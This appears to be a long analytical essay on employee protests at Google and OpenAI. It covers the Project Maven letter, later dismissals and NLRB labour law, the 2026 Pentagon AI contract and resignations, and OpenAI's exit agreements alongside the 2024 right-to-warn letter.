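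Kim recalled about a hundred signatures on the first night and a thousand within a day. After Greene defended the project at an all-hands meeting, another five or six hundred people signed that day and a thousand more the next. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018), in the *New York Times*, reported more than 3,100 signatures by 4 April, dozens of them from senior engineers. Someone had leaked the letter to the paper, which made it public. Gizmodo (2018) put the total at nearly 4,000 in May, and Reuters' *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* (2018) put it at more than 4,600 at the start of June. Kowitt gives a final figure of nearly 5,000. Google had roughly 70,000 employees, so the share who had signed rose from about 4% in April to about 7%.

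Google tried to discount the number of signatures. In a *Times* extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*, a spokesman said that most people had signed before the company had a chance to explain the project. But Kim's figures suggest that only about 1,000 of the 3,100 had signed when Greene addressed the whole company, and that some 2,000 signed afterwards. The letter also quoted and answered her earlier assurances, so even the first signers had seen part of Google's case. Google may have meant a fuller explanation, but the total kept rising through two months of explanations.

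The company later objected that the activists were a small but vocal group who did not speak for employees at large. This objection is harder to dismiss. Seven per cent of employees is a lot for a protest against a customer, but it is weak evidence of what the other 93% thought. Some of them presumably supported the contract, while others may have agreed with the letter but worried about their careers, or may never have seen it.

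Employees signed the letter by name inside Google, but the public saw only the number of signatures. The legal risk they faced therefore came from their employer, and it was unclear how far US labour law would protect a protest about a customer rather than pay or working conditions. Press reports that spring described employees resigning over Maven but did not mention Google dismissing anyone for signing.

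### What the leaks supplied

The letter is fairly specific, naming a project, a customer, a type of aerial imagery and an executive's statements. But Google had already confirmed its part in Maven to Gizmodo, and the signers disclosed nothing about the price, the contract terms or the company's plans. They had little need to, because they were disputing whether Google should do the work at all, which no document could have settled.

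The main factual dispute was whether Maven was a "customized" surveillance engine, as the signers called it. Google replied, in a statement carried by eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018), that it was using open-source object-recognition software available to any of its cloud customers, and only unclassified data. The letter contained no evidence on whether Maven was customized.

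The evidence came from people who talked to reporters. On 12 April the news site Defense One, using information from Pentagon officials, linked Maven to Google's bid for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a military cloud-computing contract worth $10 billion over ten years. Kim said the article shocked people inside the company, where managers had described Maven as a one-off.

On 31 May, The Intercept reported on leaked company emails in *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). Greene had told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. But in September 2017, Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team had written that the company's share was $15 million over 18 months and that spending was budgeted at $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept read the $250 million as Google's expected revenue, though Black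 could also have meant the Pentagon's budget for the whole programme. She also described Maven as directly related to the Pentagon's move to the cloud, which makes it hard to see the project as a small, isolated experiment.

The Intercept also obtained an internal timeline that supports the letter's description of the product as "customized". Google engineers were continually improving the product with the military, including its user interface, and a team had visited an air force base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use it. The signers were probably right about the customization, but readers could not have confirmed it from the letter alone.

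Other emails concerned publicity. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist at Google Cloud, called the subject "red meat to the media". Black expected the news to get out and asked, "Wouldn't it be best to have it released on our terms?" Google never announced the contract.

Whoever leaked these records took a different risk from the signers. The leakers' names stayed out of the press, but they had shared internal material, which confidentiality agreements typically forbid. Fong-Jones, one of the objectors, told Kowitt that she opposed leaks about products because they give managers a strong reason to tell employees less.

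### How Google responded

Google at first defended the work as harmless, telling Gizmodo in March that the software flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". In April it added that the work was meant to save lives. The term "non-offensive" was open to dispute, because software that finds a vehicle for an analyst can contribute to a strike even if it doesn't fire a weapon.

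At the all-hands meeting in March, a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid military work asked what voice employees had in the matter. Google co-founder Sergey Brin replied that being allowed to ask the question was their voice. Kim said the reply sounded so out of touch that it helped the campaign. Managers later held three two-hour sessions, one each for the American, European and Asian offices. Gizmodo, citing an attendee, reported that the sessions it had heard about included speakers on both sides. Kim recalled that managers hoped some employees would defend the contract but none did, though Kim was an organiser and may not be a neutral witness.

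Meanwhile, the protest spread beyond the letter. Reuters reported that more than 700 employees joined an internal group called Maven Conscientious Objectors. Organisers made sure a question about Maven came up at every weekly company meeting, and other employees made mocking memes. A few refused to interview job candidates.

By mid-May about a dozen employees were resigning, in what Gizmodo called the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Reuters later counted at least 13. Besides objecting to drone warfare, some complained about growing secrecy among executives and the company's sponsorship of a conservative political conference. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland who quit, told Kowitt that her work would have enabled later stages of Maven.

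On Friday 1 June Greene told her staff that the contract would run out in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Six days later Google published its AI principles, which named four kinds of application it promised not to pursue. One was weapons and other technology built mainly to injure people or to directly help injure them. Another was surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

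The signers won part of what they asked for. Google refused their first demand, to cancel the contract immediately, and said in a separate statement on its cloud business that it honours its contracts and would fulfil this one. In response to the second demand, it promised something narrower than a ban on "warfare technology" and said nothing specific about contractors. It also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

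The wording of Google's principles might not have excluded Maven, because labelling objects in a video does not directly injure anyone and the Pentagon could argue that its surveillance broke no accepted norm. The NZ Herald reported that Google said it would not have bid for Maven if the principles had existed then. Yet Google kept some connection with the project. In March 2019 The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior vice president, told staff that another company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service.

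### Why Google gave up the contract

The most direct evidence is Greene's explanation. Three people told Gizmodo that, at the 1 June meeting, she said Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) quotes their account. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018), published in the *Times*, likewise presented the decision as an attempt to head off a staff rebellion. Companies are seldom this frank, but "backlash" could mean the letter, the press coverage, the resignations or all three.

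Pichai gave employees less credit later that year. "We don't run the company by referendum," he told a conference, adding that he had listened to people who were actually building AI. The letter could still have influenced him, since dozens of senior engineers had signed it. If he meant what he said, though, the objectors' seniority and expertise mattered more than their number.

The timing suggests that the letter alone was not enough to sway Google. Staff had been signing it since about March, but in mid-May Gizmodo still thought employee pressure had had little effect. Kim said some organisers were becoming demoralised just before Greene's announcement, which surprised them.

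Press leaks probably deserve some of the credit for Google's retreat. The Intercept published the emails only a day before the announcement, and Google had already told the *Times* earlier that week that its forthcoming principles would rule out the use of AI in weaponry, so at least part of the retreat came before the emails were public. The earlier leaks had more time to influence the company. Kim thinks that exposing managers' misleading statements hurt the managers as much as anything else the campaign did, because employees stopped trusting them. Li's emails also show that executives feared bad publicity months before anyone wrote the letter.

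A dozen resignations made no practical difference to a workforce of 70,000. They may have served as a warning, since people were giving up well-paid jobs and others might follow. They came only a few weeks before the decision, but there is little other evidence that they had a separate effect.

Outside academics joined in at about the same point. More than 90 of them signed an open letter in mid-May, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, and The Intercept reported more than 700 signatures by 1 June. One signer was Terry Winograd, who had been the doctoral adviser of Larry Page, Google's other founder. Kim said the academics had a "massive effect" because they lent the employees expert credibility and put pressure on Li, who was also a professor at Stanford. This is an organiser's impression, which Google has not confirmed. The academics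 were responding to the staff protest, and an early signatory records in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (Casilli, 2018) that their letter was explicitly in support of Google employees, so the employees deserve part of the credit for its influence.

A shortage of engineers would explain why Google took the protest seriously, since such threats work best when staff are hard to replace. The signers warned that Maven would hurt recruitment, and refusing to interview candidates was a way to bring that about. The evidence for this explanation is mostly retrospective. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026), Laura Nolan said that layoffs and cost-cutting had since weakened tech workers' leverage, which may help explain why staff objections did not stop Google's 2026 Pentagon agreement. She also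 said that Google had learned from Maven to restrict internal communication, closing many mailing lists and its internal social network. If so, the company removed some of the means by which the letter had spread, much as Meta reportedly locked down its research after Haugen.

Google could afford to give up the Maven contract partly because it was small. The company told staff that it was receiving less than $10 million, and it was still pursuing the far larger JEDI contract when it dropped Maven. The expected cost of leaving was higher than the contract's price, though, because executives also saw Maven as a route to more government work. The contract was also just as small in April, when Google was defending it, so something other than its size must explain why the company conceded in June.

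On balance, the staff revolt as a whole was probably why Google did not renew its Pentagon contract, and the letter united the protesters. Before the letter, a few employees had objected through official channels without success. Afterwards, organisers recruited people for the other protests from a mailing list of everyone who had signed. The leaks then gave those recruits reasons to distrust the answers they were getting.

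The letter's influence on the AI principles is less certain. Google told Gizmodo in early March, a month before the letter became public, that it was developing "policies and safeguards" for machine learning. It later said it had seen the need for principles when it first considered the contract. It might therefore have published some principles without any protest. But the pledge against weapons looks more like a concession, because it came after thousands of employees had asked for a ban on warfare technology.

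Google withdrew that pledge on 4 February 2025. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reports that on 30 January the company's website still listed the four kinds of application it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments with shared values should cooperate on AI that supports national security, among other aims (Fortune, 2025). The signers had asked for a policy that Google would enforce, but the company remained free to rewrite its pledge, which lasted less than seven years.

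## Later protests at Google and what labour law protects

The Maven campaign showed Google employees that a protest could change company policy. Over the next eight years they tried again with a walkout, petitions, sit-ins and another letter about the Pentagon. Google met some of the walkout's demands, but it fired protesters in 2019 and 2024, and in 2026 it signed the military contract that its staff opposed.

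### The walkout and its organisers

In October 2018 the *New York Times* reported that Google had given Andy Rubin, the creator of Android, a $90 million exit package even though the company had found a sexual misconduct complaint against him credible. Rubin denied the allegation. On 1 November about 20,000 employees and contractors worldwide, by the organisers' count, walked out. Among other things, they wanted Google to stop forcing harassment claims into private arbitration, close pay gaps, set up a safe and anonymous way to report sexual misconduct, and put an employee representative on the board.

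A week later Google made arbitration optional for individual claims of sexual harassment and assault, and in 2019 it dropped the requirement for all disputes with its employees, but it did not give employees a board seat. The arbitration concession was relatively easy, since Microsoft and Uber had already made a similar one, and Sundar Pichai had told staff beforehand that he supported those taking part.

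In April 2019 two organisers of the walkout told colleagues that Google had punished them. Claire Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube, wrote that two months after the walkout her managers told her she would lose half the people who reported to her. Meredith Whittaker, who worked on AI ethics, wrote that she would have to give up that work and her role at the AI Now Institute, which she had co-founded. Google denied retaliating and said it often moved people between roles. Both women had left by the end of July.

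Neither complaint led to a public ruling. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) is the federal agency that enforces employees' right to organise. Its docket *Google, LLC* (2019) lists a retaliation charge that an unnamed worker filed in New York in April 2019 and withdrew that December.

### The dismissals of 2019

In November 2019 Google dismissed Laurence Berland, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman. Duke, Rivers and Waldman had organised co-workers against contracts with US Customs and Border Protection, according to Vice's *Google Settles With Four Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing*. In a statement carried by The Verge (2019), Google said it had dismissed the four for "intentional and often repeated violations of our longstanding data security policies", including systematically opening and sharing other employees' material.

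The Communications Workers of America, a union, filed a charge with the labour board in December. The union alleged that Google had applied new data protection rules to the four's earlier actions, according to Digital Trends' *NRLB is investigating Google for alleged union busting*. The same month, Google dismissed Kathryn Spiers, a security engineer who had written a browser notice telling colleagues about their right to organise.

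The board's prosecutors took a year to act and at first pursued only part of the case. Abril (2020), in *Google illegally fired two activist employees, federal labor board alleges*, reported that their complaint accused Google of spying on several workers and unlawfully firing two of them, Berland and Spiers. KTVZ reported that prosecutors later added Duke, Rivers and Waldman. By then Joe Biden had replaced Donald Trump as president and the board had a new chief prosecutor.

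Eidelson (2021) reported in *Google settles with employee who said he was fired over activism* that Berland settled privately in 2021. The other four went to a hearing, where the dispute was largely over documents. Masmoudi (2022) wrote on the labour law blog OnLabor that the judge ordered Google to hand over more than 1,500 documents it had tried to withhold as legally privileged. Some concerned Project Vivian, an internal effort to discourage unionisation, for which Google had hired outside consultants. Google said it had decided not to use the consultants' ideas.

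The hearing stopped during a dispute over whether the board could make Kent Walker, Google's legal chief, testify. In March 2022 the four settled on undisclosed terms. Their lawyer said the fight had exhausted them emotionally, according to Dave and Love of Reuters. Waldman had mixed feelings about the settlement because it did not make Google change its policies. No judge decided whether Google had enforced its data rules in good faith or used them as a pretext.

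### The Nimbus sit-ins

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Some Google employees occupied company offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, on 16 April 2024, after about three years of employee organising against the contract. No Tech for Apartheid, the group that organised the protest, said the sit-ins lasted ten hours and that no executive had ever responded to its concerns.

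Police arrested nine protesters, and the next day Google dismissed 28 people, including those nine, according to Fortune (2024). By the end of April, Google had punished about 50 workers in total, including those placed on administrative leave, according to a complaint that Claims Journal described.

Google said it had dismissed the protesters for illegally disrupting its business, The Washington Times (2024) reported. The organisers replied that some of the 28 had not directly taken part in the sit-ins. Fortune reported that Google disputed this. The disagreement matters legally because a company has a much stronger case against someone who occupied an office than against someone who supported the cause without joining the sit-in.

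The workers filed a charge with the labour board on 29 April 2024, asking for their jobs back. A year later the NLRB's *Google, LLC* (2024) still listed the case as open, with the charge as the only document on the docket.

### How labour law protects a protest

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 covers most private-sector employees in the United States, including those without a union. Section 7 gives them the right to form unions, bargain collectively and engage in "other concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". Section 8(a)(1) forbids employers to interfere with, restrain or coerce employees who use these rights, so an employer cannot legally fire someone for a protest that Section 7 covers.

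Unlike most whistleblower statutes, the National Labor Relations Act does not require employees to report a violation of law or complain to a particular recipient. In 1962 the Supreme Court sided with seven machinists who had walked out of a bitterly cold workshop in Baltimore, although they had no union and had broken a company rule by leaving. They had to show that they had acted together over their working conditions.

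The act covers employees but not supervisors. Congress excluded supervisors in 1947, when foremen had begun forming unions, because it thought employers were entitled to the loyalty of those who exercised their authority. The definition includes anyone, whatever their job title, who has the power to use independent judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other workers. Stapleton had people reporting to her, so the law might not have covered her even though the walkout was plainly about working conditions. Directors and vice presidents who sign a letter make it more credible, but they are the signers most likely to fall outside the act.

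Activity is concerted when employees act together, when one of them speaks for others, or when one tries to start a group effort. In the *Meyers Industries* decisions of the 1980s, the board ruled against Kenneth Prill, a truck driver who had refused to drive a vehicle with faulty brakes and had called in state inspectors. He lost because he had acted alone, even though he may well have been protecting other people on the road. A letter signed by hundreds of employees easily meets the test for concerted activity.

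A public statement by one named person can also count as concerted activity if colleagues are involved. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the labour board's lawyers treated a tweet's 4,300 likes and more than 2,100 retweets as evidence of such activity in the case of a doctor dismissed by a medical school. They reasoned that many of the people responding were undoubtedly employees.

The activity must also be for "mutual aid or protection". The leading case is *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), in which a Texas paper company refused to let employees hand out a union newsletter in non-working areas of its plant. The newsletter urged them to oppose adding a "right-to-work" law to the state constitution, and criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. The company argued that it controlled neither. The Supreme Court ruled for the employees because workers can try to improve their position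 through legislatures and courts as well as by bargaining with their employer. But the justices added that some causes are too remote from employees' interests to qualify, and left the board to decide which ones.

The board has since looked for a demonstrable link to pay, hours or working conditions. An NLRB advice memo describes two cases involving public testimony. In one, the board protected an employee's testimony to the US Senate in favour of environmental safety laws because the laws affected co-workers who handled toxic materials. In the other, a court found that a union agent's testimony to a local board, which had no connection with any employee's job, was unprotected.

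Even a protest with the right purpose can lose protection because of how employees carry it out. In the main case on disloyalty, decided in 1953, technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, were in a dispute over their contract and handed out leaflets calling the station's programmes second-rate. The leaflets did not mention the dispute. The Supreme Court let their dismissals stand because it saw the leaflets as an attack on the employer's product, not as part of a labour protest. Employees who publicly criticise a product are therefore safer if they say how it affects their work and if what they say is true.

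The rule on disruption dates from 1939, when the US Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Board could not order a metal company to take back strikers who had seized two of its buildings. Short stoppages on company property sometimes keep their legal protection, but employees who occupy it for ten hours and are arrested risk losing that protection, whatever they are protesting. The National Labor Relations Act also gives employees no general right to take confidential business files, which is one reason Google's explanation of the 2019 dismissals mattered so much.

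### Slow cases and small remedies

An employee cannot sue under these provisions and has to file a charge with the labour board instead, normally within six months. A regional office investigates, and the board's general counsel, whom the president appoints, makes the final decision on whether to prosecute. Courts do not review that decision, so a refusal ends the case. If the general counsel prosecutes, an administrative law judge hears the case. The board's members can then review the judge's decision, and a federal appeals court can review theirs.

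Employees who win can get their jobs back and recover lost wages, as mind's *United States NLRB challenges the dismissal of two Google employees* (2020) explains. The board cannot fine the employer or award punitive damages, and it subtracts what the worker earned elsewhere in the meantime, so an engineer who finds another well-paid job within a few months may be owed very little. After the 2022 settlement, Spiers said that "there is no real recourse" and that Google could fire anyone if it was willing to fight in court.

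A lawful protester therefore has a right that is difficult to enforce. Google could afford years of litigation, and the four workers in the last settlement had waited more than two years without a decision. Bad publicity and the release of embarrassing documents probably harmed a company of Google's size more than the remedy would have.

### Whether a letter about a product counts

The Maven letter was plainly concerted activity, but it is doubtful whether its purpose was "mutual aid or protection". It did not mention pay, hours, safety or job assignments. The signers' practical arguments were about Google's interests, and their main objection was on behalf of people the military might harm.

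One can reasonably argue that a decision to sell products to an army is a working condition for the engineers who build them, because it changes the nature of their jobs and some would rather resign than take part. But by that reasoning, almost any business decision could count as a working condition, and the limit that the Supreme Court described in *Eastex* would mean little.

Signers would have a stronger legal case if they also asked for the right to refuse military projects without harm to their careers, because that demand concerns job assignments and discipline. The people fired over Nimbus seem to have understood this. In their charge, quoted by National Review, they described a protest "directly and explicitly connected to their terms and conditions of work".

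Prosecutors have taken different views under different presidents. When they added Duke, Rivers and Waldman to the Google case, they treated organising against a customer as something the law might protect, but the case settled before a judge could rule on that. In 2023 the general counsel's office argued that conversations about civil rights at work were "inherently concerted", according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Protesting Racism are Protected, Labor Board Lawyers Say* (2023). That case involved Home Depot employees who wrote Black Lives Matter slogans on their aprons, and the office reasoned that racism can affect workers' terms of employment.

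The board itself, however, found that the law did not protect bar workers who went to Black Lives Matter demonstrations while off duty, even though they had acted together. The law firm Proskauer explains the decision in *When Protesting Is Not Protected*.

A memo about Microsoft, dated 10 July 2026, deals most directly with protests at technology companies. In May 2024 employees launched No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign against Microsoft's cloud contracts with the Israeli government. Months later two of them organised an event with a walkout, a vigil, speakers and a fundraiser at the company's headquarters in Redmond, Washington, according to Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026), and Microsoft dismissed both.

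Lawyers in the NLRB's advice division concluded that the dismissals were lawful because the protest had too weak a connection to workplace concerns. They noted that most of the earlier messages about Gaza, sent to senior leaders and posted on an internal platform, had not mentioned such concerns either. On this reasoning, the law would probably not protect the Maven letter.

The memo is advice to a regional office and does not bind the board or the courts. Hugh Murray, a lawyer quoted in McCarter's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest*, said that such cases depend heavily on their facts and that a board under another administration could decide differently. But the memo comes from the office that decides which cases to prosecute, so an employee dismissed today over a letter about how a product is used would probably not get a hearing.

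Labour law may now protect one employee who criticises working conditions better than a large group that criticises a business contract. Zheliabovskii (2026), writing for the human resources association SHRM, described a ruling reported in August 2026 in which an administrative law judge found that Apex Fintech Solutions had unlawfully fired an employee who attacked its diversity programmes on LinkedIn. The posts were public and under the employee's own name, but they concerned how the company treated its staff.

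### The labour board in late 2026

The board spent most of 2025 without enough members to decide cases. It regained a quorum that December, and in August 2026 the Senate confirmed two nominees, one of whom became its third Republican member, according to Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*. By custom, the board needs three votes to overturn its precedents. The new majority overturned its first in September, ending tests that had given workers some leeway for angry outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. Employees who get into heated confrontations at a protest are therefore at greater risk of losing legal protection.

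More changes are likely. The general counsel, Crystal Carey, has issued a memo naming the precedents she wants to change. OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* (2026) describes students giving up a union petition partly because they feared it would give the board a chance to reverse another precedent. Employees with a strong complaint may likewise decide not to bring it now.

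Some technology workers have lost access to the National Labor Relations Board. SpaceX dismissed several engineers in 2022 after an open letter criticising Elon Musk, its chief executive. The labour board's prosecutors filed a complaint in 2024, and SpaceX sued, arguing that the board's structure was unconstitutional. In February 2026 a regional director dropped the engineers' case because the agency that oversees labour relations at railways and airlines had claimed authority over SpaceX, according to Fox Business' *NLRB dismisses SpaceX case over fired engineers*. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the law this agency applies has no equivalent protection for collective action. The engineers' letter had a better claim to protection than the Maven letter because it was partly about conduct at work, but the labour board never ruled on whether it was protected.

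### The spring 2026 letter

In early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which was meant to keep military contractors from using Anthropic's products. Google was negotiating with the Pentagon over Gemini, its main AI model, and some Google staff had already signed a letter with OpenAI employees that February.

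On 27 April a larger group wrote to Pichai, asking him to refuse all classified military work. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reported more than 580 signers, and AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported more than 600. The signers included over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, who signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. One signer's colleague at Google DeepMind told Beatrice Nolan of Fortune that the total was around a thousand by early May.

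The letter's main argument was more technical than the Maven letter's. Classified networks have no connection to the outside world, so Google could not see what the military did with Gemini. The signers concluded that the company could not enforce any limits on mass surveillance or autonomous weapons and would have to rely on trust. Outsiders could assess this argument without internal documents, but they needed the contract to know what limits Google had asked for.

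Reports of a signed agreement appeared almost at once. Its reported terms supported the signers' concerns. The contract allowed "any lawful government purpose", required Google to help adjust its safety filters when the government asked, and gave the company no veto over lawful operations. The parties also stated in it that they did not intend the system for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, told Nolan that Google's terms lacked even the contractual guarantee on some kinds of surveillance that OpenAI appeared to have obtained.

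Google offered staff no concession and told them in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. The letter had arrived when the negotiations were almost over, whereas the Maven signers had had months before the Maven contract came up for renewal.

### Why 2018 did not repeat itself

The 2026 letter had far less support in proportion to Google's size. In 2018 between 4,000 and 5,000 people signed, or 5–6% of the roughly 85,000 employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet. A thousand signatures in 2026 came to about 0.5% of roughly 190,000 employees. The lower share does not show that the rest approved of the contract. The DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues had not heard of the letter and that many did not know about the deal, because Google had never clearly told them about the negotiations or the agreement.

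Employees had also lost the internal social network and mailing lists used to organise the Maven protest, which made this worse. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, found supporters in 2026 by posting in a discussion channel and then privately contacting people who had reacted with a heart. He heard about the signed deal from a Signal group at 11:45 pm. Organisers can still collect names this way, but mostly from people who are already paying attention.

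A weaker job market has also made it more frightening to resign. Laura Nolan, the engineer who quit over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan that companies want to invest in AI and think it may even replace engineers. The DeepMind researcher likewise thought automation had made it harder to push back. This applies less to the few people every AI company wants to hire. When Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, decided to leave in the summer, Pichai reportedly held several meetings to try to keep him and his colleagues.

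OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms before Google did, and on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements covering eight companies, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). A refusal by Google would probably not have deprived the military of AI. But Microsoft and Amazon also did military work in 2018, so the presence of rivals cannot fully explain the difference from that year. Google was also more deeply involved by now, having already supplied Gemini to as many as 3 million Pentagon staff for other work, according to The Next Web.

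The biggest change was probably that Google had more to lose by refusing. Leaving Maven had cost it a small contract and some future business. By April 2026, executives had watched the government threaten Anthropic's wider business because it held to its terms. In late March a judge had granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, calling the "supply chain risk" designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", but the case was still in court when Google signed. Staff were asking Google to risk a fight with its own government, and a thousand signatures put little pressure on it to do so.

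The 2018 protest still hurt Google's reputation with the Pentagon eight years later, though not enough to stop the deal. In March the *New York Times* reported that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, and worried that it might back out again.

### Alex Turner and other named critics

Before he signed the letter, Turner tried appealing to one person whom he believed Google could not replace. He writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) that he thought executives had learned to withstand petitions, sit-ins and even mass resignations by ordinary engineers, so he chose Dean. In late February he gathered about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed basic limits. Dean later signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The same *Times* report said that the brief had added to officials' doubts about Google.

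Turner also spent his holidays writing a 25-page proposal. It included contract terms requiring human control over the use of force and forbidding the use of AI to profile people not under investigation. It also called for a panel of senior staff to review military contracts, and a yearly report to AI employees listing any times executives overrode the panel. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sent the proposal to two senior policy staff. According to Turner, they never gave him an assessment.

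After Google signed, Turner criticised the contract on X under his own name while still employed there. He wrote that Google had admitted it could not veto uses of its AI and had agreed to change safety filters on request, and called this "Shameful". He resigned by choice and left on 9 June. His *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* says he was unemployed and had not joined another AI company. He describes executives ignoring him more than punishing him.

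Turner's account is much more specific than the letter. He gives dates, names executives and reproduces his own messages, so the people involved could contradict him. He does not quote private conversations without permission, though, and he warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions of them. His harshest claim, that Dean never threatened to resign, is also his weakest. He reasons that such a threat would have won at least some binding terms. But Google might have refused anyway, and Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal. Dean left a few months later to start a company, and no public evidence connects his departure with the deal.

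Other employees also objected under their own names. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android platform security, resigned and told colleagues in a letter that "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass", as quoted in TechRadar's article of the same name. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in London, told Bloomberg in April that the company had answered workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders. After the deal became public, she used sick leave and holiday to stop working for a time.

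Liguori kept her job through six months of open criticism, until she resigned in October with a letter urging her colleagues to "stay human", according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). American labour law generally does not cover employees in London, and the Microsoft memo suggests that it might not have protected her in California either.

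## The 2024 right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to punish staff who warn others about the technology's risks. They did not report an accident or a crime. Google's protesters had risked their jobs, but until May 2024 even people who had left OpenAI could lose pay they had already earned if they criticised the company.

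### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI, then worth about $80 billion, paid its staff largely in equity. This equity vests, or becomes the employee's property, after a set period of work, and people in Silicon Valley treat vested equity much like salary they have already received. On 17 May 2024, Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, on the news site Vox, that OpenAI was using vested equity to keep former staff quiet. The company asked people who left to sign an agreement that forbade them for life from criticising it, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity.

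Under the secrecy clause, a former employee who described the agreement to a reporter would be breaking it. Daniel Kokotajlo could talk about it because he had refused to sign. He had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress, and he resigned in April 2024. He told Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*, whose article the NZ Herald carried, that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million and made up the vast majority of his net worth. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the sum at about $2 million. He expected to lose all of the equity. His refusal left him free to give his opinion of OpenAI, but he still had a duty of confidentiality and could not reveal its internal information.

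OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. When she asked whether this was a change of policy, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." A day later Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for the clause and said he had not known about it.

Former employees then gave Vox hundreds of pages of documents, which made Altman's explanation hard to accept. In April 2023, Altman had signed the papers setting up the holding company for staff equity, and they gave OpenAI wide power to cancel that equity or stop people from selling it. Under a separation letter, departing employees had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the letter, and he admitted to staff that the provision dated from 2019.

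The documents also showed how OpenAI pressed people to sign. In two cases it gave them seven days to accept a long and complex agreement. When one man declined and found a lawyer, the company stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him that he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales in which staff of a private company can turn their shares into cash. Excluding him would have made his equity nearly worthless while OpenAI stayed private, but the company could still have said that it had never taken anyone's equity away.

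Vox published the documents on 22 May. The same day, OpenAI announced that it was dropping non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI sent messages to former staff the next day. Kokotajlo kept his equity after all, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*.

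OpenAI backed down on its exit contracts almost two weeks before the letter appeared. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage for this change, but the coverage depended on one named insider, Kokotajlo, and several unnamed ones. Kokotajlo had refused the contract, which gave reporters a person and a sum of money to write about, and the unnamed insiders gave them copies of it. The copies had more effect on the company, which first apologized after an article that didn't include them but released former staff from the contracts on the day Vox published them.

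### Thirteen signers, six without names

The letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists every signer, named or anonymous, as a current or former employee of a particular company.

| Employer and status | Named | Unnamed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 |

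The five named people from OpenAI were Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda still worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic.

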